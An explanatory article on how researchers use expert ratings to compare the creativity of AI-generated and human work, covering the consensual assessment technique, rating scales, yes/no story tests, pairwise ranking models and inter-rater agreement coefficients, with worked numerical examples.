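# Expert rating of creative work by machines and humans: scales, agreement between raters, and comparison of scores

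## How experts are used to measure creativity

Researchers often measure the creativity of a piece of work by asking people who know the field to score it. For example, several poets each score the same set of poems, and the average of a poem's scores becomes its creativity score. Psychologists made the method systematic around 1980, mainly for studies of children and students. Researchers now also use it to compare stories, pictures, business ideas and research proposals from AI systems with those from people. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, describes human experts as the gold standard in most studies of machine-made scientific ideas, because automatic measures still miss much of an idea's depth and originality.

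In studies of this kind, a work is any single thing that a rater scores, such as a story or a chess puzzle. Its source is where it came from, such as a particular model, a group of amateurs or a group of professionals.

People do the scoring because creative work, unlike a spelling test, has no answer key. Thousands of different stories would meet a request for a story about a boy and a girl, and the best may be one that nobody foresaw. Researchers broadly agree that a creative work has to be original and also has to fit its purpose or be useful in some way. This rules out a random string of words, which is original but fits no purpose, and a copied proof, which may be very useful but is not original. Kim and Runco note in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that this two-part definition is widely accepted but has proved hard to turn into a scoring rule.

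The definition does not say who decides whether a work is novel and appropriate. In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) point out that an idea that looks very original to an outsider may look pedestrian to someone who knows the domain. They propose asking experts, as prize committees, galleries and science fairs do. An expert rater is someone with recognised training or achievement in the domain, and a lay rater is someone without it. Kaufman and Baer concede that experts can fail to recognise work that changes the rules of their own field, but they think this rarely matters for the everyday creativity that most studies measure. Their argument is fair for student poems but weaker for a study of machine ideas that are supposed to open up new science.

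### The consensual assessment technique

The best-known version of the method is the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1982. Amabile and Pillemer (2012), in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, recall that the tests of the time treated creativity as a trait and were designed to show differences between individuals. Amabile wanted to know whether people's surroundings change what they make, so she needed to score the work rather than the person. In a 1979 experiment, she had university students make paper collages. Those who expected art experts to evaluate their collages generally made less creative ones than those who expected no evaluation.

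Her solution was to keep the usual two-part definition of creativity and add a second one for measuring it. Under the second definition, a work is creative to the extent that suitable observers, working independently, agree that it is.

The procedure set out in *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) starts with an open-ended task that depends little on special skills. In the collage task, everyone gets cardboard, glue and the same kind of coloured paper shapes, and has about 15 minutes to make a design that feels silly.

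Researchers recruit raters who all have some experience in the domain, and roughly the same amount. Raters need enough experience to have formed their own sense of what is good, but they need not have made admired works themselves. Amabile's group first called them "experts" and later used the term more loosely. Children and adults from many backgrounds can rate paper collages reliably, but far fewer people are suited to rating work in physics or computer programming. As a working rule, Hennessey and her co-authors suggest that raters should know at least as much about the domain as the people who made the works.

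The researcher gives the raters no criteria or training and does not let them confer. In one study of children's stories, the instructions for raters included the line "what creativity means to you can remain a mystery". Researchers do this because raters who are first taught what to look for may agree only because of the teaching.

Raters also score the works against one another rather than against the best ever made in the domain, because otherwise nearly every collage by an ordinary student would land at the bottom of the scale. A score is therefore meaningful only within its own set of works. Baer and McKool (2014), in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, point out that a poem that scores high among pedestrian poems might score much lower among better ones.

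Each rater sees the works in a different random order. If all the raters read them in the same order and grew tired and harsher towards the end, they would all give the later works lower scores, and this would look like agreement about those works.

When the task is new, raters also score technical quality, and usually aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher can check whether the creativity scores measure something different. For Amabile's collages, they did. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Baer and McKool report that the collages' creativity scores had a correlation of 0.81 with novel use of materials, 0.43 with aesthetic appeal and only 0.13 with technical goodness.

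Finally, the researcher measures how closely the raters agree by computing an agreement coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, a coefficient of at least 0.70 is high enough for the researcher to average the raters' scores for each work.

Hennessey and colleagues hold that if suitable raters independently agree that a work is highly creative, then it is. Kaufman and Baer warn that agreement alone guarantees nothing, since non-experts might well agree that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium. The two positions are compatible only because Hennessey and colleagues require the raters to be suitable. Agreement coefficients can show that raters share a standard, but not whether it is the right one, which depends on who the raters are.

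### Works made under different conditions

Amabile designed the technique for works that people made with the same instructions, materials and time. Human and machine works rarely match in this way. For example, *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared human teams with teams of AI agents, meaning several copies of a language model that discuss a problem. The people talked aloud for up to 12 minutes per problem, while the agents exchanged text under various discussion rules that no human team followed.

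Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004), in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, tested whether the technique still works when the pieces being judged respond to different assignments. They used writing by American eighth-graders from a national study that covered about 125 classrooms. The students had chosen samples of their best writing, which in some classes came from as many as 30 different assignments. The researchers selected 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems, with no more than one piece per student.

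Thirteen raters scored all 308 pieces for creativity on a six-point scale. Five were writers or editors, four were teachers and four were psychologists who study creativity, and all had experience with writing by students of that age. They worked by post and did not discuss their scores. The researchers encouraged them to sort each set into low, medium and high piles, then split the piles into six levels.

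The agreement coefficients were 0.940 for the stories, 0.957 for the narratives and 0.868 for the poems, higher than in almost all earlier studies. A large panel raises this coefficient, so Baer and his co-authors also calculated the average correlation between random pairs of raters, which was 0.76 for stories, 0.79 for narratives and 0.66 for poems. They attributed the high agreement to the unusually wide range of creativity in the sample.

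Experts can place works of quite different origins on one scale and still largely agree about their order. This matters for studies that compare human and machine work, because without it a researcher could hardly have a model's stories and a magazine's stories rated together.

Baer and colleagues stress that the scores measure the works, not their makers, because a student with a different assignment might have written something better or worse. A model might likewise do better or worse with a different prompt. If a model's ideas outscore those of people who had 12 minutes, the gap reflects both the source and the conditions, and high agreement among raters does not separate the two. All 308 pieces also came from human students of about the same age. The result plausibly carries over to a mix of human and machine work, but this experiment did not test that.

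### Varying procedures, and what can be said for the method

Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, reviewed more than three decades of research using the technique and found that procedures varied widely. In one study two raters judged 439 engineering designs, and in another 134 members of the public judged two mobile phone products. Scales ranged from three points to ten, and researchers often gave little or no justification for their choice. In one data set each rater seems to have scored more than 3,500 responses, although Cseh and Jeffries knew of no study on how many works a rater can usefully compare at once. Some researchers told raters to disregard technical execution, and others did not. Many reports left out details needed to repeat the study.

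Cseh and Jeffries want to keep the technique, but they ask how far it should be a fixed protocol rather than a loose set of principles. They call for experiments on how each choice affects the scores. That seems right, because researchers who present a method as a standard should know what happens to the scores when someone changes the scale or doubles the workload.

Still, Baer and McKool defend the technique well, arguing that it copies how every serious field already judges its own work and that it depends on no particular theory of creativity, so disproving one would not invalidate it. It has also worked well in practice. In 21 of Amabile's early studies of collages, poems and stories, the agreement coefficients ranged from 0.72 to 0.93.

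This variation makes it nearly meaningless to compare a score of 4 from one study with a score of 4 from another. Baer and McKool suggest a partial remedy, adding a few works with known, trusted scores to each new set as reference points. The problem is smaller within a single study, because the same raters score every work on the same scale. Even there, a procedural choice can affect some sources more than others. If a model's prose is more polished than the amateurs', for example, an instruction to ignore technical execution could change which of them scores higher.

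A newer objection is to requiring that experts agree. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as a lasting feature of creative judgment rather than noise. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), which collected professional creatives' judgments of AI-made designs, found shared standards on some matters, such as readable typography and functional layout, but not on others. If that is right, an average can mislead, because a design that gets 1 from half the panel and 9 from the other half has the same mean as one that gets 5 from everybody.

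### The choices in a human-machine study

Anyone who compares human and machine works has to decide which works to include, who will rate them, what scale and conditions to use, and how to analyse the scores. The study by Hu and colleagues is a good example because it cites the consensual assessment technique but departs from it in several ways. Its main result is that the AI teams' ideas scored nearly twice as high as the human teams', 0.297 against 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1.

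The works were 4,541 ideas from AI teams and 341 from human teams, on six problems such as plastic waste and staff turnover. The human ideas form the human baseline, the works a study compares with the machine's. They came from 114 teams, recruited largely through university mailing lists, so the result applies to people of that kind, not to professional problem-solvers. *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025), a study of image-making, instead recruited 27 visual artists, with about six years of practice on average, and 26 non-artists.

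Five people rated every idea. Contrary to Amabile's rules, they trained first by scoring 80 pilot ideas for each problem and meeting to agree on reference points. They also all saw the ideas in the same random order. Both choices could raise agreement, so the study's average agreement coefficients of 0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness are not comparable with those of an untrained panel.

Hu and colleagues based their creativity score on both parts of the definition. Raters gave separate marks out of ten for novelty and usefulness, and the researchers rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them. An idea with 0.9 for novelty and 0.1 for usefulness scores 0.09, while one with 0.5 for each scores 0.25. Nearly all of the AI teams' lead came from novelty, since the two sources scored about the same on usefulness, at 0.583 and 0.569.

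The conditions include what raters know about the source of a work. In a blind rating, they aren't told who or what made it. *PainterBench* (2026), a drawing test for language models, used blind rating because people may be biased against AI-made content. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite every idea, human or machine, in plain language at about 100 words, because raters might recognise a model by its style. This protects the blinding, but it means that GPT-4.1, which was itself in the competition, chose the final wording of every human idea.

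The analysis starts with the mean and spread of each source's scores. If five stories from one source have average scores of 3, 3, 5, 7 and 7, the mean is their sum divided by their number, 25 / 5 = 5. The variance measures how much the scores differ from one another. To calculate it, researchers square each score's distance from the mean (−2, −2, 0, 2, 2), add the squares (4 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 16), and divide by one less than the number of stories, which gives 16 / 4 = 4. They divide by four because the five stories are only a sample of what the source might produce, and dividing by five would tend to understate how much its stories vary. Researchers usually report a source's spread as the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance (here 2), because it is in the same units as the scores.

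A second source whose stories score 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 also has a mean of 5, but its variance is 2 / 4 = 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.7. A table of means would show the two sources as tied, even though the first wrote both the best stories and the worst.

Two groups can have similar mean ratings but different spreads. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, report blind ratings of unusual uses for a shoe and a fork, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ideas from ChatGPT-4o had a mean of 1.99 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Ideas from the more creative half of the 81 students had a mean of 2.11 and a standard deviation of 0.38. The means differ by 0.12, while the students' standard deviation is about 65% larger than the model's.

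## Rating scales and what each can record

Researchers need numbers to compare creative work from different sources. The rating format affects how much of an expert's opinion those numbers record. Raters may give a work one overall score, score several of its qualities, answer a set of yes/no questions about it, rank it among other works, or say which of two works is better.

### One score or several

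In a holistic rating, the rater gives the whole work a single number, as Baer and colleagues' raters did when they placed each student's story on a six-point scale. This is quick, and it lets raters consider anything they notice, including qualities the researcher never thought of. But the number doesn't record the rater's reasons, so a polished but dull story and a clumsy but inventive one may both get a 3 and look the same in the data.

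In an analytic rating, the rater scores named qualities separately. Hu and colleagues could see that their AI teams led on novelty but hardly at all on usefulness only because raters had scored the two separately. The researcher has to choose the qualities and decide how to combine the scores, and these choices can change the result. Hu and colleagues multiplied the two scores, so an idea with 0.9 and 0.1 would rank below one with 0.5 for each. If they had averaged the scores, the two ideas would have tied.

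A rater who loves a story may give it high marks for everything, even when the form asks for a separate score for each quality. Researchers check for this by correlating the scores. If originality and coherence scores rise and fall together almost perfectly, the raters have in effect given one holistic score twice. *CLIN* (2026), a framework for judging short Persian literary texts, distinguishes a structured evaluation, which covers originality, fluency and elaboration, from a holistic one.

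### How many points a scale needs

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), Preston and Colman asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. The scales had 2 to 11 points, except for one with 101. They compared the scales' reliability (whether a measure gives consistent results), validity (whether it measures what it should) and ability to tell things apart. Scales with two, three or four points did relatively poorly on several of these measures, and results improved with more points, up to about seven.

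A finer scale can carry more information, but only if raters can use the extra points consistently. Otherwise the extra detail is noise. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarises an influential review by Cox, who argued from this trade-off that two or three points are too few and more than nine are not worthwhile. Cox also concluded that no single number suits every purpose.

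Later findings conflict on how many points a scale should have. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* reports reliability of 0.64 to 0.67 for a four-point scale and 0.72 to 0.82 for an eleven-point one. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* cites an analysis of health questionnaires in which four to six points worked best. With more than six, the analysts usually had to merge neighbouring points to make their model fit. *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development* cites one study that found nine-point scales the most reliable and another that favoured five points over ten or more.

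Part of the disagreement may arise because a scale can look more reliable without giving more information about the thing rated. Some people habitually choose extreme points and others stay near the middle, and these habits can raise reliability because they are consistent. According to *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, one researcher found that they accounted for a larger share of the variation on a six-point scale than on a four-point one.

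Five to seven points therefore looks like a sensible default, but this evidence comes mostly from people reporting on their health, their well-being or the service in a shop. Experts comparing fifty stories might make finer distinctions, or they might tire and make coarser ones. The number of points also matters less when several raters score each work. If five raters use a five-point scale, their total can be any whole number from 5 to 25, so the average can take 21 values.

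### What the points mean

By design, the consensual assessment technique leaves raters to decide what a 3 or a 5 means. Other researchers write a description of each point on the scale. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), a language model rates stories on four criteria, each with levels from Novice (1) to Exceptional (4), and then makes one overall judgment of creativity based on all four. For originality, a story at level 3 has several imaginative ideas but may follow familiar tropes, while one at level 2 relies heavily on clichés.

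*When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (Liu, Bahja and Lee, 2026) ties a ten-point scale to readiness for publication. A 10 means the writer handles an element, such as pacing, well enough for publication. A 6 means the skill is present but unreliable, and a 2 means the element is fundamentally not working. Descriptions like these give raters a common reference, but they replace the rater's own sense of quality with the researcher's.

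Describing each score carefully does not make the steps between scores equal. On Liu and colleagues' scale, a writer might get from 1 to 2 in an afternoon but need years to get from 8 to 10. The scores put works in order, but the distances between them are uncertain, and different assumptions about those distances can change which source has the higher average.

Averaging raw scores assumes that the steps on a scale are equal, and that assumption can change which source ranks higher. Suppose source A's two stories score 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and source B's score 1 and 5. A has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. But if raters save the 5 for exceptional work, so that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as three ordinary steps, the 5 should count as 7. B's mean is then 4, which is higher than A's. Some statistical models for ordered scores do not assume equal steps.

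A ceiling effect occurs when so many works get the top score that the scale no longer separates the good from the excellent. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom. Liu and colleagues found an extreme ceiling effect when they tested three language models as judges of long stories. One model gave 10s as 93% of its scores, even though the scale set a demanding standard for a 10 and the model had been told to score weak work low. The most common score was 8 for the second model (47% of its scores) and 7 for the third (27%). The researchers dropped the first model because its scores hardly distinguished one story from another.

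Scoring works relative to one another, as Amabile's raters did, keeps ordinary students' collages from clustering at the bottom of the scale. In a study that mixes models, amateurs and celebrated professionals, the same instruction can cause that clustering. If the professionals' works take up the top of the scale, raters may score all the others within the lowest two or three points, and the scores may no longer show real differences between the models and the amateurs.

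### Showing raters example works

Researchers can also show raters a few scored works to give them all the same reference points. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, tested how this affects ratings of science and engineering ideas.

The ideas came from a collection of more than 7,000 undergraduate answers to design problems, such as how to increase the use of renewable energy. At least three raters with engineering training had already scored each answer for originality on a five-point scale, and the researchers treated those scores as the correct values for new ratings to match. They recruited 80 new raters online, all with at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and kept 72 after quality checks. Before rating an idea, 37 of them saw three example solutions to the same problem,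 with scores of 1, 3 and 5, while the other 35 saw no examples.

Each rater received 15 ideas. For each idea, they scored originality, explained the score in a sentence or two, and then scored three qualities that psychologists treat as parts of originality: uncommonness (few people would think of it), remoteness (it is far from everyday ideas) and cleverness.

The examples did not make the raters significantly more accurate. Their originality scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.44 without examples and 0.47 with them. But the basis of their judgments seems to have shifted. Among raters who saw examples, originality scores followed remoteness less closely, a statistically significant drop, and cleverness more closely, though the change for cleverness was not significant on its own. These raters also made fewer explicit comparisons in their explanations, as classified by GPT-4o.

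Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that raters without examples searched their memories for similar ideas, which drew their attention to how unusual each idea was, while raters with examples had more attention left for cleverness. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the examples or their order, and a different set or order might have affected the raters differently. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that examples are neutral. They could raise the scores of a source whose ideas are clever and lower those of a source whose ideas are far-fetched, without making the scores more accurate.

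The researchers repeated the experiment with two small language models as judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without examples, the models' originality scores correlated with the earlier ratings at 0.60 and 0.67, and examples raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.76. The models' scores for originality and its supposed parts correlated as highly as 0.99 in some cases, whereas no pair of qualities exceeded 0.67 for the human raters. The models predicted the overall score better than the human raters did, but their analytic ratings added almost nothing to the prediction.

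### Fourteen yes/no tests for short stories

A yes/no test is easier for a rater than a ten-point scale, and a set of such tests can cover many qualities. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), a much-cited comparison of professional and machine-written fiction, used this format.

The researchers started from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, in which people respond to prompts such as finding unusual uses for an object. Those tests score fluency (how many ideas), flexibility (how varied they are), originality and elaboration (how detailed they are). To apply these qualities to finished stories, the researchers asked eight people with a background in creative writing, including professors, students and a screenwriter, to propose measures. The researchers grouped the 126 proposals into 14 tests, five for fluency and three for each of the other qualities.

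Fluency means something different in this set of tests than it did originally. In the fluency tests, raters judge, for example, whether the pacing is balanced and whether the ending feels "natural and earned". In other tests, they judge whether the story is free of clichés, whether its turns are both surprising and appropriate, and whether it has a subtext. They also write a short justification for every answer.

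Chakrabarty and colleagues defended the yes/no format by citing earlier research in which reliability and validity did not depend on the number of scale points. Preston and Colman's results suggest that the number does matter for a single two-point question, but adding up the answers removes much of this problem because the total runs from 0 to 14.

The human baseline was 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, by writers including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 summarised each plot in one sentence, and people checked the summary. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 then each wrote a story from every summary, making 36 machine stories. Their stories tended to be too short, so the researchers had the models expand each one until it was within 200 words of the original. Matching the plots and lengths kept raters from favouring a source for a better premise or a longer story.

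Ten new experts rated the stories: four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with a master's degree in fiction or poetry. Three of them assessed each group of four stories, in shuffled order and without being told the source of any story. They applied all 14 tests to each story and then ranked the four by preference. Assessing a group took two hours or more. With three experts per story, the 48 stories and 14 tests produced 2,016 answers.

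The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the 14 tests on average, while GPT-3.5's stories passed 8.7%, GPT-4's 27.9% and Claude 1.3's 30.0%. The professionals did better than the models on every test, but by very different margins. For pacing, their stories passed 94.4% of the time and Claude's 61.1%. For subtext, theirs passed 88.9% of the time, and no model's passed more than 11.1%. Even the *New Yorker* stories passed the character development test only 61.1% of the time, so failing a test or two does not make a story bad.

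Experts also agreed more on a story's total score than on individual tests. Their agreement coefficient averaged 0.41 across individual tests, ranging from 0.27 to 0.66, while the correlation between their totals was 0.69. These figures come from different formulas, so it is hard to tell how much agreement improved. Experts who disagreed about which tests a story passed often agreed on roughly how many it passed. The very large gap between the sources must also have helped, because experts who agreed only on which stories were professional would still have produced similar totals.

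A total doesn't show which tests a story passed, so two stories with 7 points each may have no passed test in common. Every test counts equally, so fluency, which has five tests, can add more to the total than originality, which has three.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) notes, among other limits, that its yes/no answers may miss nuances and that its highly literary human texts may overstate the gap between people and machines.

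### Later results with the tests

The 2023 pass rates are for models that developers have since replaced. In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 plots to 17 newer models and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judge the results. They used only the five tests on which the original experts had an agreement coefficient of at least 0.40 and Qwen's answers were close enough to the experts'. The table compares the results for three models from early 2025 with the experts' 2023 verdicts.

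| Test (% of answers that were "yes") | *New Yorker*, 2023 | GPT-4, 2023 | Claude 1.3, 2023 | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending feels earned | 92 | 19 | 33 | 75 | 75 | 92 |
| Diverse, convincing perspectives | 72 | 17 | 19 | 25 | 33 | 33 |
| Free of clichés | 92 | 44 | 19 | 67 | 58 | 50 |
| Original form | 64 | 8 | 0 | 50 | 42 | 58 |
| Reader gains an original idea | 75 | 19 | 11 | 17 | 33 | 17 |
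| Judge | Experts | Experts | Experts | Model | Model | Model |

Averaged over the five tests, the newer models passed about half, against roughly a fifth for GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Most of the gain was in endings and form, with little in original ideas. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the judge changed. Hou and colleagues told the new judge to be "extra harsh" and that most answers should be negative. They had checked its answers against the experts', but only for the 36 machine stories of 2023. It scored no *New Yorker* stories alongside the new ones, so the results don't measure how far ahead the professionals still were. Three of the smallest models had no stories that passed on perspectives, form or original ideas, so those tests could not separate them (a floor effect).

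*NarrativeLoom* (2026) returned to human experts, with four professional writers and producers applying the tests to 40 stories that people had written with the help of GPT-4o. Half were written through an ordinary chatbot and half through a system that offers continuations from several AI personas. The persona system's stories passed 9.72 tests on average and the chatbot's 5.00. But in the larger set from which these stories came, the persona system's stories were about 3,800 words long and the chatbot's about 1,900. Chakrabarty and colleagues had matched lengths to rule out this advantage. The 9.72 total includes 4.38 out of 5 for fluency but only 1.07 out of 3 for originality.

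Experts have since judged machine fiction more favourably in other formats too. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), several language models and 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors. According to the summary of this study in *Fabula* (2026), judges with a similar background to the writers found in blind experiments that models with extra training on an author's works could write short prose in that author's style.

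### Rankings and pairwise comparisons

Raters can also judge works without a scale, by ranking several or choosing the better of two. They then do not have to agree on what a 4 means. Severity, a rater's tendency to score the same works lower than other raters do, does not affect the result either, because a harsh rater and a lenient one can prefer the same story.

Neither format records how much better one work is than another. In the 2023 study, the experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time, but a first-place ranking is the same whether the story won narrowly or by a wide margin.

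A ranking of four stories contains six pairwise results, because it places each story above or below every other. The number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 1,128 (48 × 47 / 2) for 48 stories, so researchers usually collect only some of the comparisons and use a statistical model to estimate a score for each story from the results.

The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each source a positive number called its strength. The probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths:

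P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose raters compare three sources, with 30 comparisons for each pair. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and A beats C 24 times. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly. With these strengths, the probability that A beats B is 4 / (4 + 2), or about 67%. The probability that B beats C is 2 / (2 + 1), also about 67%, and the probability that A beats C is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%.

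Real results rarely fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make each source's expected number of wins equal its actual number. One method starts by giving every source a strength of 1, so each is expected to win 15 times per pairing and 30 times in total. It then multiplies each strength by its source's actual wins divided by its expected wins. A's strength becomes 44 / 30 = 1.47, B's stays at 1, and C's falls to 16 / 30 = 0.53. Repeating the calculation with the new strengths brings them closer to the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

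Only the ratios between strengths matter, so strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions. Many leaderboards convert the strengths to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, A would be about 120 points ahead of B. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) lists creative-writing ratings from Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 has 1467 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 1444 and the much older Claude 3 Haiku has 1214. Opus 4.6 should therefore beat Haiku about 81% of the time but Sonnet only about 53%.

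On EQ-Bench, a separate leaderboard where a language model is the judge, the same models rank in the reverse order, with 1991 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 1965 for Opus 4.6. The higher numbers do not mean better writing, because each leaderboard has its own opponents and zero point.

The model's main assumption is that one number per source is enough. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because each pairing draws attention to a different quality, no set of strengths can reproduce the pattern. A source that wins every comparison also causes a problem, because its estimated strength grows without limit. Researchers then need more comparisons with stronger opponents, or a method that limits extreme estimates.

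A win rate means little unless the reader knows the opponent. In the example above, A wins 80% of the time against C and 67% against B, although the quality of A's stories is the same in both comparisons. A high win rate also doesn't show that the winner is good. If Chakrabarty and colleagues had compared only the machine stories, Claude 1.3 would probably have come first, even though its stories failed 70% of the tests.

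The experts who rated the *NarrativeLoom* stories also chose the better story in each pair, and they picked the persona system's in 38 of 40 choices (95%). They had also applied 14 tests, of which the winning stories passed about ten on average and the losing ones five. The win rate alone doesn't show these levels, since it could also have been 95% if the two sources had passed 13 tests and 9, or 5 and 1.

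## Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers can choose among several agreement coefficients, and the same ratings can give 0.4 on one and 0.7 on another. The value also depends on whether the coefficient describes one rater or a panel's average, and on how much the works differ.

### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of works to which two raters give the same rating. Suppose two experts read 100 stories and decide whether each is original. Both say yes to 10 stories and no to 70. Each says yes to 10 more that the other rejects. They agree on 80% of the stories.

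That sounds good, but each expert says yes to only 20 stories. Two people who said yes at random to 20% of the stories would both say yes to 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2) and both say no to 64% (0.8 × 0.8). They would agree 68% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 80% observed agreement and 68% agreement expected by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each expert had said yes to half the stories, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

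In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), three people graded how relevant engineering documents were to a search. Two pairs of raters agreed on almost the same share of items, 76.7% and 77.2%, but their kappas were 0.51 and 0.36.

Kappa is hard to interpret when one answer is rare. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), annotators judged whether expressions were novel, and said yes only 7% of the time. The researchers therefore used a version of kappa that sets chance agreement from the number of possible answers, which makes it 50% for a yes/no question. Kappa was 0.78, which corresponds to 89% agreement. Under the ordinary formula, chance agreement would be about 87%, and the same ratings would have a kappa of only about 0.15.

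Both figures are correct, since the annotators agreed on most expressions because most were plainly ordinary, but agreed much less about which ones were novel. The lower figure is more useful to a researcher who wants to pick out the most original works.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss's kappa extends it to three or more. Fleiss's kappa uses the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer for each work. Suppose three experts answer yes or no for ten stories. They are unanimous on six, which count 1 each, and split two to one on the other four, which count 1/3 each because only one of the three pairs agrees. Observed agreement is (6 + 4/3) / 10 = 0.733. If half of all the answers were yes, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.733 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.47.

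### Counting near misses

On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps as worse:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average disagreement observed / average disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two experts score 100 stories from 1 to 3, and each gives thirty 1s, forty 2s and thirty 3s. They give the same score to 60 stories and differ by one point on the other 40. Chance agreement is 34%, so ordinary kappa is (0.60 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or 0.39.

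By chance, the experts would be one point apart on 48% of the stories and two points apart on 18%. With linear weights, a two-point gap counts twice as much as a one-point gap. Expected disagreement is then 0.48 + 2 × 0.18 = 0.84, observed disagreement is 0.40, and weighted kappa is 0.52. With quadratic weights, a two-point gap counts four times as much. Expected disagreement rises to 1.20, observed disagreement stays at 0.40, and weighted kappa is 0.67. The experts' scores are the same in all three calculations, so readers need to know which weights a paper used to interpret its weighted kappa.

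Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but allows any number of raters, and it still works when some raters skip some works. *HumorRank* (2026) used it for comparisons of jokes in which the three annotators' sets of pairs only partly overlapped. The formula is:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For scores with equal steps, disagreement is the squared difference between two scores. Suppose two raters give four stories the scores (1, 2), (2, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 5). The squared differences within each story are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference across all pairs of the eight scores, regardless of story, which is 4.57 here. Alpha is 1 − 0.5 / 4.57, or 0.89. Ordinal alpha uses only the order of the points and does not assume equal steps.

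### The same order or the same score

The intraclass correlation divides the variance in scores into a part that comes from the works and a part that comes from everything else:

intraclass correlation = variance between works / (variance between works + variance from raters and error)

The intraclass correlation has two main versions, which treat raters' severity differently. Suppose one rater gives five stories 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale, and a more lenient rater gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The consistency version ignores severity, and it is 1 here because both raters put the stories in the same order with the same gaps. The absolute-agreement version is lower because the second rater scores every story two points higher. It adds the variance between the raters' averages (2) to the variance between the stories (2.5) in the denominator, which gives 2.5 / (2.5 + 2), or about 0.56.

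Consistency is enough for comparing sources when every rater scores every work, because a harsh rater lowers every source's average by the same amount. When raters score different works, a source can score lower just because harsher raters scored its works. Researchers can prevent this by giving each rater the same mix of sources, or use a statistical model to estimate each rater's severity.

In *Automatic Creativity Measurement in Scratch Programs Across Modalities* (2022), a study of projects in the Scratch programming language, three experts scored the creativity of one project's code at 82, 42 and 84. Because of differences like this, the researchers switched to Kendall's tau, which compares only the order of the works and runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for the same order. On code, one pair of experts had a tau of 0.91, but in another pair one expert ranked a project first and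 the other ranked it sixteenth, so differences in severity explain only part of the disagreement.

### One rater and a panel

A panel's average is more reliable than one expert's score because individual errors partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, the average of six raters has one sixth of the error variance of a single rater. The Spearman-Brown formula uses this to predict the reliability of a panel of k raters from the reliability of one:

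panel reliability = k × single reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × single reliability)

It also works backwards:

single reliability = panel reliability / (k − (k − 1) × panel reliability)

Suppose a paper reports a reliability of 0.90 for the average of six raters. The reliability of a single rater is then 0.90 / (6 − 5 × 0.90) = 0.90 / 1.5, or 0.60. Both numbers are correct, but 0.90 applies to the averaged scores that the researcher analyses, while 0.60 indicates how far one expert's score can be trusted.

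The difference can be much larger. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gathers published agreement figures for hundreds of qualities that people judge in writing and humour. One of them comes from a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, in which 66 people rated how sarcastic a synthetic voice sounded. The intraclass correlation was 0.15 for one rater and 0.92 for the average of all 66, as the formula predicts.

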